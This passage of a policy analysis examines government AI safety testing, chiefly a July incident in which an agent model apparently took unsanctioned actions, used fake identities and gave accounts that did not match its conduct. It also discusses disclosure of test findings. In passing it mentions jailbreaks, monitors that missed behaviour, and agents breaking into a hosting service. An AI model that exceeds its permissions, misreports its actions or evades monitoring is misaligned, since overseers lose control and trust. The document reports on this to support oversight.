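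Anthropic's claim about Fable 5 is the only statement in these accounts that is relevant to such filters. It is plausible, since an agent that writes malicious code and tries to add it to a stranger's project is fairly easy to notice. But UK AISI did not run the exercise with the filters on, so nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed the claim. Anthropic also reported that a different system, a monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards, would probably have missed the behaviour in its earlier Mythos 5 incident because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified.

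UK AISI and OpenAI both emphasised that the public doesn't get models in this configuration. That is true of Fable 5, but iTnews pointed out that invited customers of Mythos 5 also get it without those classifiers. These customers may well give the model internet access too, so the test conditions were closer to their actual use than the caveat suggests.

### How well the accounts check each other

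When two parties report on the same event, each can catch what the other leaves out. Anthropic could not credibly have played down the fake identities after UK AISI had published them, and UK AISI could not have blamed the model alone when Anthropic had the faulty instructions. For the October analyses, the two organisations agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the full transcripts, while a larger group saw redacted versions. Outsiders have seen only excerpts of the transcripts.

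The two analyses are not fully independent. The teams discussed their findings as they worked, and both used Claude models to study Claude. Järviniemi and colleagues used Opus 5, one of the models they were testing, to run the simulations and classify the answers. Anthropic used a Claude model to invent the results of the agent's actions. An error common to Claude models could therefore have affected both analyses. UK AISI is sharing its transcripts with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for a separate review.

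The incident also can't show how common such behaviour is. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, or 21 per cent. Sampling error alone would allow a true rate of about 11 to 35 per cent, and that calculation assumes independent runs. These runs weren't independent, because some agents used what others had left behind. They also came from one difficult exercise, partly with faulty instructions, and UK AISI chose that exercise to compare two cyber ranges, not to reflect normal use of the model.

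### What each party changed

UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and resumed most of its testing around 1 October. By then, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, it had tightened control of internet access, started monitoring evaluations as they ran and reviewed how it designs them, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Anthropic said AISI had also publicly committed to running this kind of test without internet access until it has stronger controls. Removing access makes the tests somewhat less realistic, and realism was the reason AISI had allowed it. AISI (2026) called such protections essential whether or not models behave as expected, but it also investigated the model's conduct because people increasingly leave AI agents to work unsupervised.

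Ticong reported that Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened containment and monitoring. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, covers the British incident together with those in tests by the company's own partner.

OpenAI announced a review of how it agrees the scope of outside tests, how quickly testers report incidents, and how it handles requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. It did not name any changes in the announcement. The last item could directly affect UK AISI, whose capability evaluations depend on models with lowered safeguards.

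## What was not published, and the arguments for and against publishing it

The July accident led to an unusual amount of publication, but most of the institutes' planned tests have produced no public report. Both institutes have announced running totals of their work, so outsiders can estimate how much is unpublished.

### Counting the tests

NIST announced in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. UK AISI said in December 2025 that it had tested more than 30 models. Both totals are now out of date, because the institutes have since tested Fable 5, GPT-6 Astra and several Chinese models. The table compares these totals with the number of reports on named models. The two joint reports from 2024 count toward both columns.

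| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Official total | More than 40 evaluations (May 2026) | More than 30 models (December 2025) |
| Reports on named models by then | 4, or 5 if the one on DeepSeek V4 Pro came first | 3, covering 5 models |
| Those on American models | 2 | 3 |
| Those with a safeguard test | 2 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek) | 1 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Named models covered since | GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 | At least 8 |
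| Those with any finding on safeguards | Both | GPT-5.5, Kimi K3 |

The British column relies on the titles and summaries in UK AISI's list of posts, plus its December cyber report. The column leaves out research papers that happened to use named models.

By May 2026, CAISI had published reports on American models for at most 5 per cent of its evaluations, and only one of those reports covered safeguard tests. UK AISI had named about one in six of the models it had tested and had published a safeguard test of one model.

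These shares are rough, mainly because one model may count as several evaluations. The Claude report covers four subjects and the o1 report three, so if CAISI counts each subject as an evaluation, those two reports account for 7 of the 40. NIST's total also seems to include tests done after release, and it's unclear whether it includes Chinese models, which CAISI tests without an agreement. Customers would have little use for a safeguard test of an unreleased model anyway, although the developer's own staff may already be using the model.

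The count also misses findings that developers published. In September 2025, posts by Anthropic and OpenAI mentioned government testers' attacks on the safeguards of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, outsiders therefore knew something about the safeguards of five products by the end of 2025, when UK AISI had tested more than 30 models. Even on this generous count, the large majority of tests produced no public evidence about a named product's safeguards.

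Some of the missing reports date from the start of testing. In May 2024 UK AISI wrote that it had tested an unnamed frontier model before deployment and would "share more in due course". Its first report on a pre-deployment test came six months later and covered a newer model.

The American center has published even less since the summer. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report from June 2026 that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they implemented Executive Order 14409. Assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, still came out in July, so officials may have made an exception for foreign models or lifted the pause for a few weeks. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, and by November the center still had not resumed them, according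 to ABC News.

### Seven kinds of missing material

Published reports have gaps too, though these are harder to notice than a missing report. For most kinds of missing material, somebody has already published something similar.

| What is missing | Example | Closest thing anyone has published |
|---|---|---|
| The agreements | Terms of the American testing agreements | Britain's general memoranda with companies |
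| Whole reports | Most of CAISI's 40 or more evaluations | The Claude 3.5 Sonnet report |
| One subject within a report | UK AISI's biology findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 | US AISI's scores on a public biology test |
| Details of attacks | The wording of Known Attack #1 | UK AISI's post on its automated jailbreak technique |
| How the safeguards work | The design that government testers saw for Fable 5 | Anthropic's papers on its classifiers |
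| The developer's response | What Anthropic did about the 2024 jailbreaks | OpenAI's account of its one-day repair of ChatGPT Agent |
| Weaknesses left open | Any that a company decided to tolerate | Nothing specific from a government test |

Some published results also leave out the models' names. The business magazine Raconteur described attack results for 22 anonymous models, in which 1.8 million attempts produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, or about one success in 29 attempts. The figures probably come from the public attack competition that UK AISI worked on with Gray Swan AI.

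Developers' responses are hard to find even when the findings are public. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), a study from Harvard's Belfer Center by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, drew 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. It classified 211 as adverse findings about identifiable models or developers that might pose a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for a significant risk. The companies had not publicly documented a specific, proportionate response to 154 of the 179, or 86 per cent.

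Casper and his co-authors counted a response only if the company described a specific measure, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly linked it to the finding. The 86 per cent would include a company that fixed a flaw without saying so, and might include one that described a repair without linking it to the finding, as Anthropic's paper on its redesigned classifiers did. The figure is best read as an upper limit on how often companies did nothing, though it is still a fair measure of how often outsiders cannot find out what they did.

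### Who decides

No public statement about the American agreements explains who may approve or block a report. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about the agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. The June pause suggests that officials above CAISI can stop publication altogether, whatever the center and the developer have agreed.

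Trump's June order created a separate process for models with advanced hacking abilities. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) reproduces a letter in which Budd, a North Carolina Republican, summarised the order to two White House officials. As Budd reads the order, the director of the NSA decides when it is appropriate to share assessments with developers and researchers. His summary doesn't mention anyone deciding what to tell the public. The White House has not released the framework it finalised in August, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026), so nobody outside can check whether it assigns that decision to anyone.

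UK AISI seems to make most of these decisions itself. It presented the anonymity in its trends report as its own choice. The UK government says the institute regularly shares its findings with AI companies, national security partners and international counterparts. But the published memoranda with developers don't establish whether a company can veto a report or only ask for changes, and the Claude report doesn't show what, if anything, Anthropic asked the institutes to leave out.

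Outside government, at least one evaluator has made such terms public. METR, the nonprofit that is reviewing the transcripts of the July accident, used nonpublic information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its Frontier Risk Report. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the four companies let METR publish without their approval. Companies that accepted this condition from a nonprofit could presumably accept a similar one from a government, though a government, unlike a nonprofit, could then take their products off the market.

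### Reasons to withhold

Testers with inside access can find attacks that an outsider would need months to discover, so publishing those attacks could help criminals do real damage. Evaluators' past disclosures provide a partial test of this danger. In 2024 the two institutes reported that a public jailbreak still worked on a Claude model that Anthropic was selling. In February 2026 UK AISI announced its automated jailbreak technique. METR found that changing a single setting relabelled an AI agent's traffic so that Anthropic's internal monitoring missed it, a finding Charnock and colleagues repeat in their paper. Nobody appears to have publicly traced a crime to any of these disclosures.

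That is weaker evidence than it sounds. A criminal who learned something from a government report would have no reason to admit it, and the institutes withheld the details that worried them most. The record somewhat supports publishing scores and describing types of weakness, but it can't show that publishing complete methods would be safe.

As a compromise, software security researchers report a flaw privately, give the company time to repair it and then publish. UK AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre explored in September 2025 how far such practices could work for AI safeguards. They would suit software flaws like those in ChatGPT Agent better than jailbreaks, which attackers can adapt after a repair. For jailbreaks, a long delay or permanent secrecy about the wording would make sense, but an institute could still report that it had found a universal jailbreak and that the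 developer's repair had stopped it.

Government testers may learn developers' trade secrets. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. An evaluator who can see the probabilities a model assigns to each word can sometimes work out the model's size. Evaluators who work with several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. The paper recommends precautions used in other industries, such as confidentiality agreements, secure rooms for reading documents and accounts that expire automatically.

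These risks come mainly from giving testers access, whether or not they publish anything. Publication adds a smaller risk, since an editor can remove secrets from a report. Anthropic has published more about its classifiers than any government tester has, including how the final version weighs its two scores. The company could fairly reply that it chose what to reveal and when. That is a good argument for letting developers remove trade secrets from a report, but not for withholding the whole report.

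The US government classifies its benchmarks for hacking ability, for sensible reasons. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them, and a foreign intelligence service could learn which kinds of attack worry the NSA. But UK AISI has shown that a government can keep the solutions to its hacking exercises private and still publish the scores. American officials might object that foreign spies could use scores to identify which model is worth stealing, but developers already publish that information, as OpenAI did when it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical".

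**Goodwill.** A developer can stop cooperating if a tester embarrasses it. This hasn't obviously happened. Anthropic gave both institutes much deeper access in 2025 than the 2024 report describes, although that report had shown that Anthropic's safeguards failed against old attacks. OpenAI let UK AISI test GPT-6 Astra before release, a few months after news of the institute's universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. But both companies may have approved those disclosures beforehand, and the record would look the same if an institute had already censored itself to stay on good terms. UK AISI did lose access to Mythos 5.1 weeks after its report on the July accident, but the White House's request explains that better than resentment on Anthropic's part.

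The argument is stronger in America after the Fable 5 episode, because CAISI belongs to the department that suspended the model over a reported jailbreak. A developer that knows of an unrepaired weakness now has a reason to keep it from CAISI, and would have more reason if the finding were going to be published. Officials could reduce the problem by promising not to ban a model because of what its developer voluntarily disclosed, but a government that believed a model was truly dangerous would be wrong to keep that promise.

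CAISI has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News. Its staff have to choose between writing up the last test and running the next one. Readers may also take a good result as a guarantee. Raconteur reported complaints from OpenAI and Anthropic that the British and American institutes test in different ways. A ranking drawn from both sets of results could therefore be misleading. These are reasons to keep reports short and their limits clear. CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment avoided the ranking problem by putting several companies' models through the same tests.

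### What outsiders lose

Without a published report, outsiders can't check a company's account of its own safeguards, such as Anthropic's report of CAISI's praise for Fable 5. Most other evidence also comes from the companies. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that developers ran 68 per cent of the 519 evaluations in 75 system cards themselves. Developers also fund some of the outside evaluators. CAISI and UK AISI don't depend on developers for their budgets, so it matters more when they don't publish.

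Defenders of the present system can reply that a private check still protects the public because officials can act on it, just as aircraft inspections protect passengers who don't read the reports. But aviation regulators ground planes under published safety rules, whereas the letter that took Fable 5 off the market gave no details of the concern.

The Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, compared AI testing with car safety. The American road safety agency crashes cars into walls, then analyses and publishes the results, so buyers can compare cars and carmakers can see where a competitor did better. Unlike crash-test results, details of how a filter fails can help someone get past it, so the comparison works much better for publishing scores than for publishing methods.

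Two studies show how little outsiders can work out from companies' own documents. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises they had made to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. They divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company shares information with government, and looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13 per cent. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

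A zero in that study can mean that a company did nothing, or that it acted but did not disclose it. The companies had not generally promised to publish evidence, and they have good reason not to reveal how they protect their model weights. Wang and colleagues acknowledged this but argued that companies could often disclose more without harming their finances, reputation or security. They recommended that future commitments include a way for the public to verify them, such as a report from each company after six months. The testing agreements have the same weakness, because the public cannot tell a company that acted on every CAISI finding from one that acted on none if neither discloses what it did.

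*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so an unrealistic standard doesn't fully explain the low scores. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" where a commitment was needed. The scores measure written promises, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest. But vague promises make even published test results hard to use. If a company never stated how long its safeguards should withstand an expert, a report that UK AISI broke them in seven hours can't show that the company fell short.

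Withholding findings also deprives other developers of useful information. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that faults in their systems had let material bypass the filters, so any other company could check for the same mistake. Private reports would have helped only the company that received them. An institute can privately share general lessons, but only with the developers it works with, and confidentiality may prevent it from explaining where a lesson came from. Budd made a similar point about researchers and also argued that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid insecure Chinese models. He asked the White House to allow publication "to the extent possible", which is compatible with most of the security arguments against publishing.

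Publication doesn't guarantee that anyone will act, as the Belfer Center's 86 per cent suggests. Governments had taken up 40 of the study's 211 adverse findings in some way, and only one case involved binding action. Confidential reporting may even have a better record of repairs, since OpenAI made several engineering changes after UK AISI reported to it privately. But outsiders know about those changes only because OpenAI chose to describe them, and companies are more likely to describe successes. The Belfer Center study can't settle which route works better, because it covers only published findings.

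### Claims that no published score can settle

Even complete publication would leave some questions open. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that governments increasingly want evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, while testers mostly observe what the model does. A model that hides an objective during a test produces the same results as one that never had it. They reviewed 21 laws, voluntary codes and other instruments and examined seven closely. Each of the seven involved at least one claim that independent evaluators could not get the access to check. This result depends partly on their judgement, because they coded the access themselves, using what evaluators routinely had in 2024 and 2025.

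Seth and Sankarapu want laws to limit how much weight behavioural tests can carry, and want evaluators to examine models' internal activity as well. They cite work in which simple probes of that activity caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers, with false alarms on 1 per cent of honest ones. That work required access to the model's weights or internal activity, which outside evaluators rarely get. Seth and Sankarapu concede that research into models' internals is too immature to provide the missing proof alone.

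Their argument applies only in part to safeguards against misuse, since testers can prove that a safeguard is breakable without knowing anything about the model's internals. The Mythos 5 accident supports their argument about the model's conduct, because the model's answers about the attack didn't match what it did. But testers discovered the mismatch by watching the model's behaviour in a realistic task, so better behavioural tests can still catch much that simple questions miss.

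### Proposals for access and disclosure

In January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues proposed a standard way for evaluators and companies to describe outside access to models, with three levels. At AL1, evaluators can only send prompts and read outputs, and they get minimal information about the model. At AL2, they also get substantial information and a limited view of the model's internals, such as word probabilities. At AL3, they can examine the model fully and retrain it. The researchers consider time separately, from no access before release to more than 20 working days. UK AISI and another evaluator, Apollo Research, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

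Charnock and colleagues designed the levels for capability evaluations, and they only partly fit government safeguard tests. When UK AISI attacked OpenAI's biological safeguards, it had detailed design information, as at AL2, but apparently couldn't see the model's internal activity. A scale for safeguards would also need to record whether testers could see classifier scores and whether the developer had switched off account bans. Still, publishing a label would reveal almost nothing secret. If CAISI's verdict on Fable 5 had carried one, readers would at least know whether the researchers had studied the filters' design or had only typed in prompts for a few days.

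Charnock, Williams and colleagues went further in September, recommending that independent evaluators work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. METR tried this at Anthropic in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the company's internal monitoring. In July and August, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The evaluators couldn't query the model involved or directly inspect some of the infrastructure data. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting such evaluators.

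The paper is mainly about how companies control the AI they use internally, so it would not directly replace a test of a public chatbot's filters. But its four levels of disclosure are useful for any kind of test, and most of the government record is near the bottom of that scale.

| Level of disclosure | What the public learns | Similar government testing |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Most of CAISI's evaluations |
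| Statement | That a test took place, by whom and why | The mention of the institutes in OpenAI's o1 system card |
| Summary | Scope, main findings, access and limits | UK AISI's sections in the GPT-6 Astra card |
| Detailed report | Methods and evidence as well | The joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet |

Charnock and colleagues warn that a bare statement can create a false sense of security. They recommend detailed reports at least every three months. The developer could redact sensitive material but not findings that were merely unfavourable, and the evaluator would state whether a redaction affected the conclusions. They also consider an "exit clause" that would let a developer block the findings, as long as the evaluator could still disclose the purpose and dates of the test. That might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would suppress the reports that outsiders most need.

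The redaction rule would suit government tests too, and nobody would have to work from a company's offices. Its weakness is the difficulty of deciding what counts as sensitive. Officials who blacked out nearly all of 132 pages about the White House framework also had a list of permitted grounds for redaction. The rule would be much stronger if an independent person could read the full report and overrule redactions, but the paper leaves final editorial control with the evaluator.

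The Federation of American Scientists wants outside assessors for the NSA's secret benchmarks, which would be a more limited reform. Security-cleared agencies would keep the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services. This would add a second expert review of classified work, which is valuable when publication is impossible.

Developers accept outside testing in principle but want some control over it. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, wrote that third-party assessments can help confirm safety claims "in appropriate contexts", and OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes independent evaluations as critical to safety. Neither document commits a company to publishing unfavorable results.

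State laws may give outsiders a way to get information without depending on the federal government. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, discusses California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models. Under it, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies can check the claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches, and Illinois also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, though it isn't clear what counts as a violation. Seth and Sankarapu are less impressed with SB 53 because an earlier bill, which the governor vetoed, would have required third parties to determine whether models were safe.

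These proposals have overlapping authors, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. Casper co-wrote the Belfer Center study and both papers led by Charnock, while Sophie Williams worked on the September paper and the Carnegie report. One of the Carnegie report's authors has since joined Anthropic. The recommendations also have a practical limit, because California's law relies on what companies disclose. A CAISI finding would probably become public through that law only if the developer included it in its own documents.
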